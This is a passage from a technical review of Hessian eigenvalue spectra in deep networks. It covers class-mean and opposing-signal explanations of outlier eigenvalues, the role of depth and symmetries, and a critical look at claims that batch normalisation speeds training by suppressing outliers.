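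Measurements show that the outliers come from G, although this does not follow from the algebra alone. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan estimated the spectra of H, G and R separately for VGG-11, an image classifier with 28 million weights, trained on 5,000 MNIST digits per class. G had outliers at about the same places in its spectrum as H. R had no outliers but accounted for most of the bulk.

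Papyan found that R was never negligible, although Sagun and colleagues had suggested that it would average out to almost nothing if the slopes of ℓ were uncorrelated with the network's second derivatives. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, G grew until about the point where the training error stopped falling quickly, then shrank until it was negligible next to R. One reason for the decline is that, with cross-entropy, Aᵢ is close to zero once a network predicts the right class with near certainty, and G shrinks with Aᵢ.

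### Class means

With cross-entropy, the network turns its outputs into a probability for each class. Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, used the form that Aᵢ then takes to rewrite G as a sum over examples and possible labels. In a slightly rearranged notation,

G = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_c pᵢ(c) gᵢ(c) gᵢ(c)ᵀ

Here gᵢ(c) is the gradient that example i would produce if its label were c, whether or not that is its real label, and pᵢ(c) is the probability the network assigns to c.

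Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to "cat" for a photograph of a cat, and let u be the gradient of the cat output minus the gradient of the dog output. The real label produces the gradient −0.1u, and the wrong label produces 0.9u. Weighted by the classifier's probabilities, the real label contributes 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 times uuᵀ to G, and the wrong label contributes 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 times uuᵀ. Nine tenths of the curvature therefore comes from the wrong label, so the ordinary gradients, which use only the real label, are a poor guide to G.

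Earlier researchers had called G a covariance of gradients. Papyan pointed out that G is an uncentred second moment, and that the outliers arise because the mean is not subtracted. Le Cun and colleagues had found the same mechanism in a linear unit with uncentred inputs, where a shared mean adds its squared length to one eigenvalue.

A classifier has many such means. Papyan grouped the vectors by real class and hypothetical label, for example all cats treated as dogs, and called the average of each group a cross-class mean. Averaging a class's cross-class means over the wrong labels gives its class mean. G then splits exactly into four parts:

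| Part of G | Eigenvalues, 3 classes | Eigenvalues, 10 classes | Place in the spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 3 | 10 | Outliers |
| Spread of cross-class means around their class mean | 3 | 80 | A small group of its own |
| Means for the real labels | 3 | 10 | Near zero after training |
| Spread of single examples around their cross-class mean | The rest | The rest | Main bulk of G |

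The counts are upper limits. Each class has K − 1 cross-class means, and their deviations from their own average span at most K − 2 directions, so there are at most K(K − 2) such directions in total. The means for the real labels are averages of ordinary gradients, which roughly cancel once training has converged.

The number of outliers that the class means produce depends on the angles between them. Take three classes whose weighted means each have squared length 10. If the means are perpendicular, they produce three eigenvalues of 10. If each pair has a cosine of 0.5, the means share a component and produce one eigenvalue of 20 and two of 5. If they point 120 degrees apart in a plane, they sum to zero and produce two eigenvalues of 15, and the third is zero. This explanation is therefore consistent with either K or K − 1 outliers for K classes.

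*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* describes a typical spectrum for K classes, with one eigenvalue farthest out, K − 1 less extreme outliers, a group of about K² smaller ones and the main bulk. This pattern fits class means that share a common component. The ResNet-50 in *Hessian Surgery* has eight clear outliers for ten classes and a ninth eigenvalue near zero, which looks more like the case where the means cancel. But that measurement used only 128 images, about 13 per class, which is too few to be sure of the count to within one outlier.

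Papyan tested the account with three architectures on three image collections, using 20 training-set sizes from 10 to 5,000 examples per class. Papyan tried 100 learning rates for each combination, which took 18,000 training runs, and kept the rate with the lowest test error in each setting. The dot products between class means form a K × K matrix, and its eigenvalues predict the outliers without any analysis of the huge matrix G. In the plots for VGG-11, the predictions were usually close to the top K eigenvalues of G and never above them. The other three parts of G can only add curvature, so the predictions could not exceed the eigenvalues, and the evidence for the account is how small the gap was.

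Papyan also removed the parts one at a time for a VGG-11 trained on 136 CIFAR-10 images per class. Subtracting the class-mean part eliminated the outliers, subtracting the cross-class part eliminated a small group of eigenvalues, and subtracting the within-class part eliminated the main bulk of G. Removing the means for the real labels had no visible effect. The small group was visible only on a logarithmic scale. In this network it lay below the main bulk, whereas in the schematic spectrum it lies between the bulk and the outliers.

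These subtractions locate the large eigenvalues in the class means at one moment of training, but they do not alter training or show why the class means grew. The structure also takes time to form. In ResNet-50 and VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the cross-class means first clustered by hypothetical label, so "cat treated as dog" lay near "truck treated as dog". They regrouped by real class around epoch 18 in ResNet-50 and epoch 10 in VGG-16, out of 350 epochs.

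If the outliers reflect classes, moving the weights along their eigenvectors should affect some classes more than others. In *Hessian Surgery*, a small move along the top eigenvector raised accuracy on cats, frogs and dogs and lowered it on planes and horses. Twenty steps perpendicular to the outlier directions changed each class's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly every direction in a network with 23 million weights is flat.

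### Groups of examples with opposing gradients

*Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) traces the sharpest curvature to groups of images much smaller than the thousands averaged in a class mean. The "outliers" in the title are unusual training examples, not eigenvalues. The paper's standard example is CIFAR-10 images with a bright blue sky. Many of these images show planes, but others show birds or something else. A change to the weights that makes the network treat sky as evidence of a plane lowers the loss on the plane images and raises it on the others by a similar amount.

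Such a conflict can produce large curvature in the Gauss–Newton matrix. Suppose 1% of the images are planes against sky and 1% are birds against sky, and the network cannot yet tell them apart, so it gives each class a probability of ½. Let u be the gradient of the plane output minus the bird output, and suppose it has length 100 and is the same for all these images. The two groups have loss gradients −½u and ½u, which cancel, but their curvatures add. Each image contributes ½ × ½ × 100² = 2,500 along u, so the 2% of images contribute 50 to the average over the dataset. If all of them were planes, the network could fit them easily, and at a probability of 0.99 they would contribute only about 2.

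The conflict therefore keeps the curvature high without this showing in the gradient. If the later layers double their response to the sky, the curvature quadruples to 200. Rosenfeld and Risteski argue that training amplifies such features because using the sky is an easy way to reduce the loss before the network has learned to recognise wings. They use this to explain progressive sharpening, the tendency of λ₁ to rise during training.

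They made the argument precise for a network with two linear layers:

f = c(b·x + b₀·x₀)

The useful features x appear in every example. The opposing feature x₀ appears in a small fraction of them with a random sign, and the target rises by the same amount whichever sign it has. Any nonzero weight b₀ on x₀ helps the fit for one sign and hurts it for the other, so the best solution has b₀ = 0. The curvature along b₀ is still c²α, where α measures the strength of the opposing feature. To fit the useful part of the target, whose coefficients have length ‖β‖, the network has to increase c, which raises this curvature. If the opposing feature is strong enough, the sharpness provably starts between α and 3α, falls at first, and then climbs to at least ⅝‖β‖α. With ‖β‖ = 10, that is 6.25α, at least twice the starting value. The proof covers squared error and infinitesimally small steps. It does not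 cover partly useful signals, such as sky in an image.

To look for opposing groups in real networks, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and recorded the loss on every image. At a given step, they picked the images whose loss had just risen or fallen most and sorted them by eye into groups of twenty. Besides skies, they found wheels and headlights, which can belong to a car or a truck. The losses of paired groups swung in opposite directions, and the swings grew and shrank. These images also had much larger gradients than random images, and much more curvature along the top eigenvector of the full Hessian.

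In a cleaner test using a plain sky-coloured square, the network's internal response to the square grew quickly at first. Then the prediction began to oscillate, mostly in the direction of the "plane" class, and the response slowly declined. In a VGG-11 trained with a learning rate small enough to prevent oscillation, the response to such features kept growing. The same pattern of opposing losses appeared in other image classifiers and in small language models, where one opposing pair was text with a colon followed by "the" and text with a colon followed by a new line.

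Rosenfeld and Risteski pick out the groups by eye, which is a weakness. They give no formal definition of a feature or a group, and their cutoff of twenty images is arbitrary. A small network fitting a smooth curve also developed opposing groups, even though its data were evenly spaced and contained no unusual points. A group therefore depends on the network's internal features as well as on the data. They conclude that the outlier directions are "precisely" the directions of opposing signals, but their evidence ties particular groups only to the top eigenvector, not to each of the K outliers.

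Papyan's account is compatible with this one, since both attribute the curvature to large gradients that many examples share. But Papyan groups the examples by class, and averaging over a whole class would dilute a feature found in 1% of the images. Opposing groups may therefore explain the few sharpest directions during training, while class means may explain why there are about K outliers near the end.

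### When does an outlier separate from the bulk?

A shared direction in the gradients does not guarantee an outlier. As in the random-matrix test for covariance matrices, it must be strong enough to stand out from sampling noise. Liao and Mahoney, in *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models* (2021), calculated where the boundary lies for several models with a single vector of weights. The simplest is logistic regression at zero weights, on Gaussian inputs with variance 1 in every direction and a mean of squared length ρ. If c is the number of weights divided by the number of examples, then for large data sets an eigenvalue leaves the bulk only when ρ exceeds √c. It then lies at

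λ = ¼[1 + ρ + c(1 + ρ)/ρ]

while the bulk ends at ¼(1 + √c)². With 512 weights and 2,048 examples, c is ¼, the threshold is 0.5 and the bulk ends at 0.5625. A signal of ρ = 0.8 gives an eigenvalue of 0.59, barely outside, and its eigenvector has a squared overlap of only 0.46 with the true mean. At ρ = 2, the eigenvalue is 0.84 and the squared overlap 0.83.

A second kind of isolated eigenvalue depends on the weights and not on the mean of the data. In logistic regression, it appears below the bulk as the weights grow and merges back into the bulk as they grow further. Liao and Mahoney also obtained two separate bulks from inputs with two different variances and no classes. A second bulk in a measured spectrum therefore does not by itself confirm the cross-class explanation, though Papyan's subtraction experiment is more specific evidence.

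These formulas describe fixed weights. Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Alignment of Stochastic Gradient Descent for High-Dimensional Classification Tasks*, followed the Hessian through training. Their first model is a single-layer classifier on k Gaussian clusters with linearly independent means, trained by SGD on one fresh example per step. They proved that, when the clusters are tight enough, the weights and the top k eigenvectors of each class's part of the Hessian end up almost entirely within the space spanned by the cluster means, after a number of steps proportional to the input dimension. In this model, the outliers are present from the start, and the weights come to align with their eigenvectors during training.

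In the second model, the outliers themselves emerge during training. The data form an XOR pattern, four clusters in which opposite corners share a label, and separating the labels requires two layers. When the hidden layer is wide and training succeeds, the second layer's part of the Hessian develops four outliers. There are four hidden clusters but only two labels, so in this case the number of outliers follows the structure the network has learned. SGD sometimes settles on a poor classifier, and then fewer outliers emerge. The theorem is about how the weights align with the outlier directions, whereas later experiments measure gradient alignment.

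*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) links a similar transition to learning, though its isolated eigenvalues are negative and lie below the bulk. Montanari and Wang studied two-layer networks whose target depends on only a few directions of the input. Gradient descent finds some of these directions within a fixed number of steps, but after any fixed number of steps the weights are still almost perpendicular to the others, called "hard" directions. They proved that if the number of examples per input dimension exceeds a threshold, the Hessian then develops negative eigenvalues whose eigenvectors point partly along the hard directions.

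Gradient descent moves away from a point along directions of negative curvature. If the learning rate η times the eigenvalue λ is −0.01, each step multiplies the component in that direction by 1.01. In 5,000 dimensions, a random start has an overlap of roughly 1/√5000 ≈ 0.014 with a given direction, which takes about 430 steps to grow to order 1. Close to the threshold, the negative eigenvalue barely separates from the bulk, so this growth takes longer. Montanari and Wang use this delay to explain grokking, in which a network first fits its training data and only much later does well on new data.

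For a single neuron learning the square of the input's component along one direction, the predicted threshold is about 6 examples per dimension, and simulations agree. The best algorithm known needs only 0.5. The eigenvalue threshold is proved, but the claim that gradient descent then learns the hard directions rests on a heuristic argument supported by simulations.

### Can depth produce outliers by itself?

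All these accounts start from structure in the data, but Deng and colleagues prove that depth alone can split the spectrum of a linear network with balanced data. The main idea of the proof can be seen in a chain of L weights, all equal to 1, whose product is the output. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is 1, so with squared error and an exact fit, the Hessian is an L × L matrix of ones. Its only non-zero eigenvalue is L, because every layer can change the same output and their curvatures add up. In a wider network, some changes to the input–output map can be made by only one layer, and these have an eigenvalue L times smaller.

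For a target map of rank r with d₀ inputs and d_L outputs, the upper cluster contains r² eigenvalues and the lower cluster contains (d₀ + d_L − 2r)r. Simulations with 10 inputs, 16 outputs and rank 4 produced the predicted 16 and 72 eigenvalues. The ratio stayed close to L when Deng and colleagues added a tanh after each layer, so it does not depend on strict linearity.

The counts show that data still matter in this model. If r, d₀ and d_L are all equal, the lower cluster is empty and no split occurs at any depth. Depth sets the size of the gap, but the target's rank and the input and output dimensions determine which directions fall on each side. "Balanced" here means only that all input directions have equal variance and the r directions of the target are equally strong.

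The count of r² is also too high for classifiers, because a target with ten independent outputs would give 100 large eigenvalues, while measured classifiers have about ten.

Measurements by Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, help to reconcile the two accounts. They trained a three-layer fully connected network with 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10, after rescaling the 100 strongest input directions to equal variance. The Hessian spectrum had three levels: 9 outliers, about 900 directions with substantial curvature, and the bulk. The figure of 900 comes from multiplying the 100 input directions by 9 independent outputs; there are 9 rather than 10 because softmax ignores a constant added to all the outputs. Kühn and Rosenow attribute the 9 outliers to the mean gradient of the outputs, in line with Papyan. ReLU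 activations are never negative, so the gradients do not cancel when averaged over examples.

If Deng and colleagues' formula carried over to this network, depth would triple the eigenvalues of 81 of those 900 directions. This would split the middle level, leaving the class-mean outliers above it. On this reading, depth and class means explain different gaps in the spectrum. Depth can still enlarge the outliers, since a gradient shared by all layers is longer than a gradient in one layer.

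### Why are the other eigenvalues so small?

Most directions are flat because a network has many ways to compute nearly the same function. In a linear network with output W₂W₁x, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, changes the weights but not the output. With 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, the network has 460 weights. Because of these exact symmetries, G has no curvature in 400 directions, which leaves only 60 others.

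A ReLU between the layers breaks most of these symmetries, but only weakly. Kühn and Rosenow introduced it gradually, with a parameter ε that multiplies negative activations by 1 − ε, so ε = 0 is the linear network and ε = 1 is ReLU. They used a network that already fitted its target exactly, so R was zero. Almost all the eigenvalues that had been zero grew in proportion to ε² and remained small even at ε = 1. Twenty stayed at exactly zero, one for each hidden unit, because rescaling a ReLU unit's weights still leaves the output unchanged. Three extra outliers appeared, one per output, from the non-zero mean gradient.

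One experiment compared the top 5,000 Hessian eigenvectors of the CIFAR-10 network with the flat directions of the same network without its ReLUs. A random vector would have 99.8% of its squared length in the space spanned by those flat directions. The roughly 900 high-curvature eigenvectors had almost none there, apart from the 9 outliers, which had somewhat more. The rest of the 5,000 lay almost entirely within the flat space. Since the top 5,000 covered about 95% of the 900 non-flat directions, the remaining 400,000 or so eigenvectors must also lie almost entirely within the flat space.

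This fits Papyan's finding that the bulk comes mostly from R. G is zero along an exact symmetry of the function at any weights, so any curvature the loss has there must come from R. Low-variance input directions also make some of the bulk flat, but in this network they account for about 27,000 directions, compared with 383,000 from symmetries.

The evidence is weaker for other architectures. The network reached only 53% test accuracy, and without rescaling the inputs, the boundary near 900 blurred. Kühn and Rosenow also extended the account to a small one-dimensional convolutional network. Because a convolution reuses the same few weights at every position, a kernel of 11 weights has only 11 continuous symmetries of this kind. How much of the bulk these symmetries explain in full-size convolutional classifiers such as VGG-11 is still an open question.

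## What did Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao find about outliers and training speed?

In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues found that image classifiers without batch normalisation had much larger outliers relative to the rest of the spectrum, and that networks with large outliers trained slowly. They concluded that outliers slow training and that batch normalisation speeds training up by suppressing them. Later work mostly supports the finding that normalisation suppresses outliers. The claim that outliers cause the slowness has weaker support, because the experiment meant to test it also changed other things.

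### How batch normalisation works

Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function to it. Batch normalisation standardises the sum over the current mini-batch. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the method and placed it just before the nonlinear function. If x is the sum for one example, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that sum over the batch, the normalised value is

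y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ and β along with the weights, so the network can restore the original mean and scale if that lowers the loss. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the sums 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a batch of four examples become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. In a convolutional layer, μ and σ² are averages over image positions as well as examples. After training, fixed averages replace the batch statistics, so a prediction no longer depends on the other images in the batch.

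The mean and variance depend on the weights, so the gradient has to include this dependence. Ioffe and Szegedy give the example of a layer that adds a trainable number b to its input and then subtracts the mean. The subtraction cancels b, so changing b can't affect the loss. An optimiser that treats the mean as a constant still keeps changing b in the same direction. In their early experiments, training diverged when they computed the statistics outside the gradient step. With the full gradient, their ImageNet classifier matched the original's accuracy in 14 times fewer steps.

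### Spectra with and without normalisation

Ghorbani and colleagues noticed that the outliers of VGG networks lay much further from the bulk than those of ResNets, and suspected that batch normalisation caused the difference. They added it to networks that lacked it, removed it from networks that had it, and compared the spectra.

| Network | Images | Weights | Batch size | Initial learning rate | Spectra compared |
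|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 | 460,000 | 128 | 0.1 | After 48,000 steps |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | Over 10 million | 128 | 0.1 | After 5,058 steps |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | Over 11 million | 32 | 0.045 | At the end of training |

In all three networks, the largest eigenvalues were much further from the rest without normalisation. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao also tracked the outlier ratio ζ throughout training for ResNet-32, and it was consistently higher without normalisation. These results count against the idea that the data alone determine the outliers, since the images were the same in both versions. However, the paper lists only one learning rate per architecture, with no separate rate for the version without normalisation.

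Papyan's *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* offers an explanation. Papyan attributes the top outliers partly to the global mean of a layer's features, which all the class means share. Batch normalisation subtracts this mean, so the class means shrink and the outliers move back towards the bulk. The outliers do not vanish completely, because the classes still differ from one another.

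The linear unit from the first section behaves the same way. Subtracting its mean output changes w·x to w·(x − x̄), where x̄ is the mean input, so the outlier disappears just as it does when the inputs are centred.

Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for wide, fully connected networks with random weights. They studied the Fisher information matrix, which for squared error equals the Gauss–Newton matrix G. Without normalisation, its top eigenvectors are each output's average gradient over the data, and its largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to the network's width M. Subtracting each output's mean over the data makes these average gradients zero. If the number of examples grows in proportion to M, the largest eigenvalue then grows no faster than √M, and in simulations it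 hardly grew at all.

Karakida and colleagues also found that in many settings, normalising only the middle layers could not remove the largest eigenvalues. Neither could layer normalisation, which standardises over the units of a layer for each example separately. Their theorems cover Gaussian inputs and untrained weights, but two experiments on trained networks gave results consistent with them. In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) put a single normalisation layer at the end of a 110-layer ResNet and obtained about two thirds of the accuracy gain that normalising every layer gives. Yao and colleagues removed batch normalisation from one part of a ResNet-32 at a time. Removing it from the last of the three stages raised the Hessian's trace the most and reduced accuracy the most.

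*Is Batch Norm unique?* (2020) compares several normalisation methods on a 26-layer network without residual connections, all at the same learning rate. After 50 training steps, most methods had suppressed the outliers, but layer normalisation had not. This supports both the 2019 finding and the theory of Karakida and colleagues. At initialisation, though, the batch-normalised network had the wider spectrum, so batch normalisation suppressed the outliers during the first steps of training. Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, similarly found that DenseNets, another family of image classifiers, start with higher sharpness when they have batch normalisation.

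The effect of removing batch normalisation on λ₁ during training also varies with depth. When Yao and colleagues removed it from a ResNet-32, the Hessian trace rose to about 10,000, compared with about 2,000 for the unmodified network, and the range of eigenvalues widened. In a ResNet-20, both the trace and λ₁ fell. A network can have a lower λ₁ but a higher ratio ζ, so the ResNet-20 result does not directly contradict Ghorbani and colleagues. Yao and colleagues did not report ζ.

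### The conditioning argument

Why would outliers slow training? Ghorbani and colleagues gave two reasons. One, which the next section examines, is that the outliers draw the gradient into their own directions and leave little of it for the rest. The other is conditioning. In the quadratic model of the first section, even with the learning rate at the stability limit of 2/λ₁, each step multiplies the error in direction i by

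|1 − 2λᵢ/λ₁|

which is very close to 1 when λᵢ is tiny compared with λ₁.

The harm from slow progress in the flat directions depends on how much those directions contribute to the loss. To gauge this, Ghorbani and colleagues added up the absolute values of all the Hessian eigenvalues of a converged ResNet-32 without batch normalisation. Eigenvalues in a small interval around zero made up almost 50% of the total. On a quadratic loss, direction i contributes ½λᵢeᵢ², where eᵢ is the remaining error in that direction, so if the errors are about the same size in every direction, the flat directions account for about half of the remaining loss.

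To estimate roughly how slow these directions could be, suppose ten equal outliers make up half of the total and the other 460,000 eigenvalues share the other half equally. Each outlier is then 46,000 times as large as each bulk eigenvalue. With a learning rate of 1/λ₁, halving the error in a bulk direction takes about 32,000 steps. That is a large part of the training run, in which the last drop in the learning rate came at step 80,000. The real bulk is far from uniform, so some of its directions would converge much faster and others would hardly move.

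The assumption of equal errors matters a lot here, and Ghorbani and colleagues did not measure the errors. If the typical error in a flat direction were a tenth of that in a steep one, the flat directions would hold only about 1% of the remaining loss. The weights may not need to move at all along many flat directions, because the network computes nearly the same function wherever they lie along them. The sum of absolute values also includes negative eigenvalues, and in the quadratic model the loss has no minimum along the corresponding directions. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledged that a network's loss is not quadratic, but considered the intuition valid in practice.

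Their outlier ratio, ζ, is also an indirect measure of conditioning. It compares λ₁ with λ₁₀ in a ten-class problem, while the argument depends on the much smaller eigenvalues in the bulk. If a network has λ₁ = 100, λ₁₀ = 1 and a typical bulk eigenvalue of 0.1, lowering the bulk eigenvalues to 0.001 would make training along the flat directions 100 times slower without changing ζ.

### Normalising with whole-dataset statistics

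Ghorbani and colleagues then tested their hypothesis that batch normalisation helps by suppressing outliers. Earlier work had found that training becomes slow and unstable if the mean and variance in batch normalisation come from the whole dataset instead of the mini-batch, so they predicted that outliers would be present in this case. They trained one ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with mini-batch statistics and another with whole-dataset statistics. After 6,000 steps, the network with whole-dataset statistics had strong outliers and the other did not. The network with strong outliers also trained much more slowly.

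The two networks had roughly the same largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and the same scale of weights throughout training. Ghorbani and colleagues took this as evidence that λ₁ alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to train. This is consistent with the quadratic model, where gradient descent converges at very different speeds on two losses with the same λ₁ if the other eigenvalues are much smaller in one of them. Explaining batch normalisation by the largest curvature alone would leave out this difference.

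Ghorbani and colleagues plot the loss of both ResNets but do not state whether the one with mini-batch statistics trained at the same learning rate as the one with whole-dataset statistics. In the appendix, they describe the whole-dataset experiment as "quite difficult to run". They had to divide the learning rate by 100 and start with at least 400 steps at a rate of zero so that the statistics could settle. The normal rate for ResNet-32 was 0.1, which implies a rate of 0.001. Another network, Inception V3, would train this way only at a rate of one millionth.

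If it kept the normal rate of 0.1, we can learn little about outliers from the comparison. At small learning rates, the number of steps needed to halve an error is inversely proportional to the rate. If halving the error along a flat direction takes 350 steps at 0.1, it would take about 35,000 at 0.001, with or without outliers. We would still need to explain why whole-dataset statistics require such a low rate. λ₁ cannot explain this, because it was about the same in both networks, so on a quadratic loss they would have about the same stability limit.

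If both networks trained at 0.001, the comparison is more informative, but the bulk could explain the difference as well as the outliers could. Each step then multiplies the error in direction i by 1 − ηλᵢ, and neither λ₁ nor ζ appears in that expression. One network can therefore be slower simply because its flat directions are flatter. This is plausible because, with equal λ₁, a wider gap below the outliers means smaller eigenvalues beneath it. *Separating the Effects of Batch Normalization on CNN Training Speed and Stability* (2020) analyses convolutional layers one at a time and finds that batch normalisation speeds up training by raising the smallest eigenvalues.

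The gradient calculation's treatment of the normalisation statistics may be another confounder. The 400 steps at a learning rate of zero replaced "the default mean of 0.0 and variance of 1.0", which suggests that the network used running averages, updated from batch to batch, and treated them as constants when computing the gradient. Ioffe and Szegedy found that this kind of procedure made training blow up. Bjorck and colleagues also found that updating the mean and variance only every other batch removed the benefit of high learning rates.

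Treating the statistics as constants could also bring back the outliers. Suppose the linear unit subtracts a stored number equal to its current mean output. Its outputs do not change, but its derivative is x again instead of x − x̄, and the largest eigenvalue returns to 301 times the others. The unit's λ₁ rises sharply, while the ResNet-32's did not, so this example can be only part of the explanation. But it shows how one change could produce both the outliers and the slow training without either causing the other.

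Ghorbani and colleagues correctly predicted that outliers would appear in the slower network, which is some evidence for their hypothesis. But the experiment does not separate the effect of the outliers from the effect of the learning rate or the altered gradient. That would require a comparison at matched learning rates with the normalisation held fixed.

The abstract published at ICML, a machine learning conference, is more cautious than the preprint's. In the preprint's abstract, Ghorbani and colleagues wrote that they explain how outliers and the concentration of the gradient affect optimisation speed "through both theory and experiments". In the ICML abstract, they report the same two phenomena but offer only a theoretical rationale to "partially explain" them, and they make no explicit claim about speed.

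### Residual connections

A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, so the block needs to learn only a correction. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the spectrum of a ResNet-32 with and without these connections after 40,000 steps. All the eigenvalues were substantially closer to zero without them. This was unexpected, because the loss had looked much smoother with residual connections in two-dimensional plots.

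Yao and colleagues also found that removing residual connections lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 92.05% to 89.8% for ResNet-32 and from 93.59% to 87.38% for ResNet-56. If the connections raise curvature and still improve the network, low curvature is not the same as easy training. In the quadratic model, a loss with Hessian eigenvalues of 100 and 1 has more curvature in every direction than one with eigenvalues of 10 and 0.01, but its flatter direction converges ten times faster when each loss is trained at its best learning rate.

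Yao and colleagues, however, found that removing residual connections slightly increased λ₁ and the trace at all four depths from 20 to 56 layers. They tried several initial learning rates for each network and kept the best, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues list a single learning-rate schedule for ResNet-32. Different learning rates may explain why the two results disagree, since the rate affects how sharp the loss becomes during training.

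Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) reported in a short workshop paper, *The Effect of Network Depth on the Optimization Landscape*, that deeper networks have more outliers and that residual connections substantially reduce this effect. This is compatible with their earlier result if removing the connections shrinks the bulk more than the outliers. Yao and colleagues found better evidence against equating low curvature with easy training when they removed batch normalisation from a ResNet-20, which became both flatter and less accurate.

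### Other explanations of batch normalisation

Ioffe and Szegedy proposed that batch normalisation works by reducing internal covariate shift. As the early layers change during training, they change the distribution of inputs to the later layers, which have to keep adapting. Fixing the mean and variance of those inputs should make training the later layers easier.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this by adding random noise after each normalisation layer of a VGG network. The noise had a non-zero mean and changed at every step, which made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalised one, and much better than the one without normalisation. They also measured the shift as the change in each layer's gradient when the layers before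 it were updated, and found that batch normalisation often increased it. This is strong evidence against the original explanation.

Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so the gradient remains reliable over a longer step. When they moved along the gradient of the VGG network, the gradient changed far less with normalisation, by a factor of nearly 100 early in training. Other ways of rescaling the activations had a similar effect. They also proved bounds on how fast the loss and its gradient can change.

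Ghorbani and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both objected that these bounds hold for one layer at a time and do not limit the curvature of the whole network. In the previous section's chain of L weights, for example, the full Hessian has an eigenvalue L times the curvature of any single weight. The measurements along the gradient do not have this weakness, but they show how far one can safely step, which depends mostly on the steep directions, rather than how much progress a step makes in the flat ones.

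Bjorck and colleagues compared networks with and without batch normalisation at the same learning rate, which the whole-dataset experiment may not have done. With batch normalisation, their 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 in 165 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. Without it, the rate had to be 0.0001, and training took about 2,400 epochs. When they trained the normalised network at 0.0001, it did no better than the unnormalised one. A rate of 0.003 gave intermediate results. Batch normalisation therefore helped this network mainly by allowing a higher learning rate.

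This fits the conditioning argument, in which outliers slow training by forcing the learning rate down. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that outliers slow training much at a given learning rate. However, Bjorck and colleagues did not measure the Hessian, and they gave a different reason for the limit on the learning rate. During updates that made training diverge, activations grew through the network and became orders of magnitude larger in the later layers than in the early ones. Batch normalisation prevents this build-up by rescaling the activations in every layer.

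Bjorck and colleagues' gradient measurements connect the two explanations. At initialisation, the unnormalised network predicted almost the same class for every image, so different images pushed the weights in similar directions. For a typical weight in layer 54, the contributions from all images and positions added up to a gradient about 2.6 times smaller than the sum of their absolute values. With batch normalisation, the contributions nearly cancelled, and the gradient was about 113 times smaller than the corresponding sum. They argued that the large shared part of the gradient limits the learning rate, which may then be too small for the part that depends on the image. In the accounts of Papyan and of Karakida and colleagues, a large shared gradient also produces outliers.

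Another explanation, from *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018), is that normalisation helps by separating a weight vector's length from its direction, so that training can optimise each separately. Weight normalisation makes the same separation without batch statistics and has similar benefits in experiments.

De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, argued that batch normalisation helps deep residual networks mainly by keeping the gradient well behaved at initialisation, and that this benefit has little to do with the learning rate. In a freshly initialised network without normalisation, each residual block doubles the variance of the signal, so the variance grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over 50 blocks. With batch normalisation, each block adds a variance of only about 1. The 100th block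 then contributes about 1% of the variance of its output, so it passes its input on almost unchanged, and the gradient remains well behaved even at great depth.

If this explanation is right, scaling down the blocks should work as well. De and Smith removed batch normalisation and multiplied the output of each block by a trainable number that started at zero, a method they call SkipInit. With this method, a 1,000-layer network reached 94.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.6% for batch normalisation. Without any such scaling, 100-layer networks failed at every learning rate they tried, down to about 0.001. Bjorck and colleagues needed a rate ten times lower for their unnormalised ResNet, so the two results do not conflict.

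De and Smith also varied the batch size. With small batches, the best learning rates were similar with and without normalisation, and far below the rates at which training diverged. They attribute this to gradient noise, which limits the useful learning rate before curvature does. With large batches, normalised networks could use higher rates and performed better. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation reached 75.0% accuracy with batches of 256, and one with SkipInit instead reached 74.9%. With batches of 4,096, the network with batch normalisation still reached 74.9%, but the one with SkipInit reached 70.8%.

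Ghorbani and colleagues trained their ResNet-32 with batches of 128 and their ResNet-18 with batches of 32. De and Smith found little benefit from a higher stable learning rate at these batch sizes. If the same is true of these two networks, the cap that λ₁ places on the learning rate was probably not the main reason they trained slowly without batch normalisation. However, De and Smith did not measure eigenvalues, and scaling down the blocks may itself reduce the outliers. Gilmer and colleagues later found that several initialisation methods for unnormalised networks work mainly by lowering λ₁ early in training.

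## Does it slow learning that gradients point along the outlier directions?

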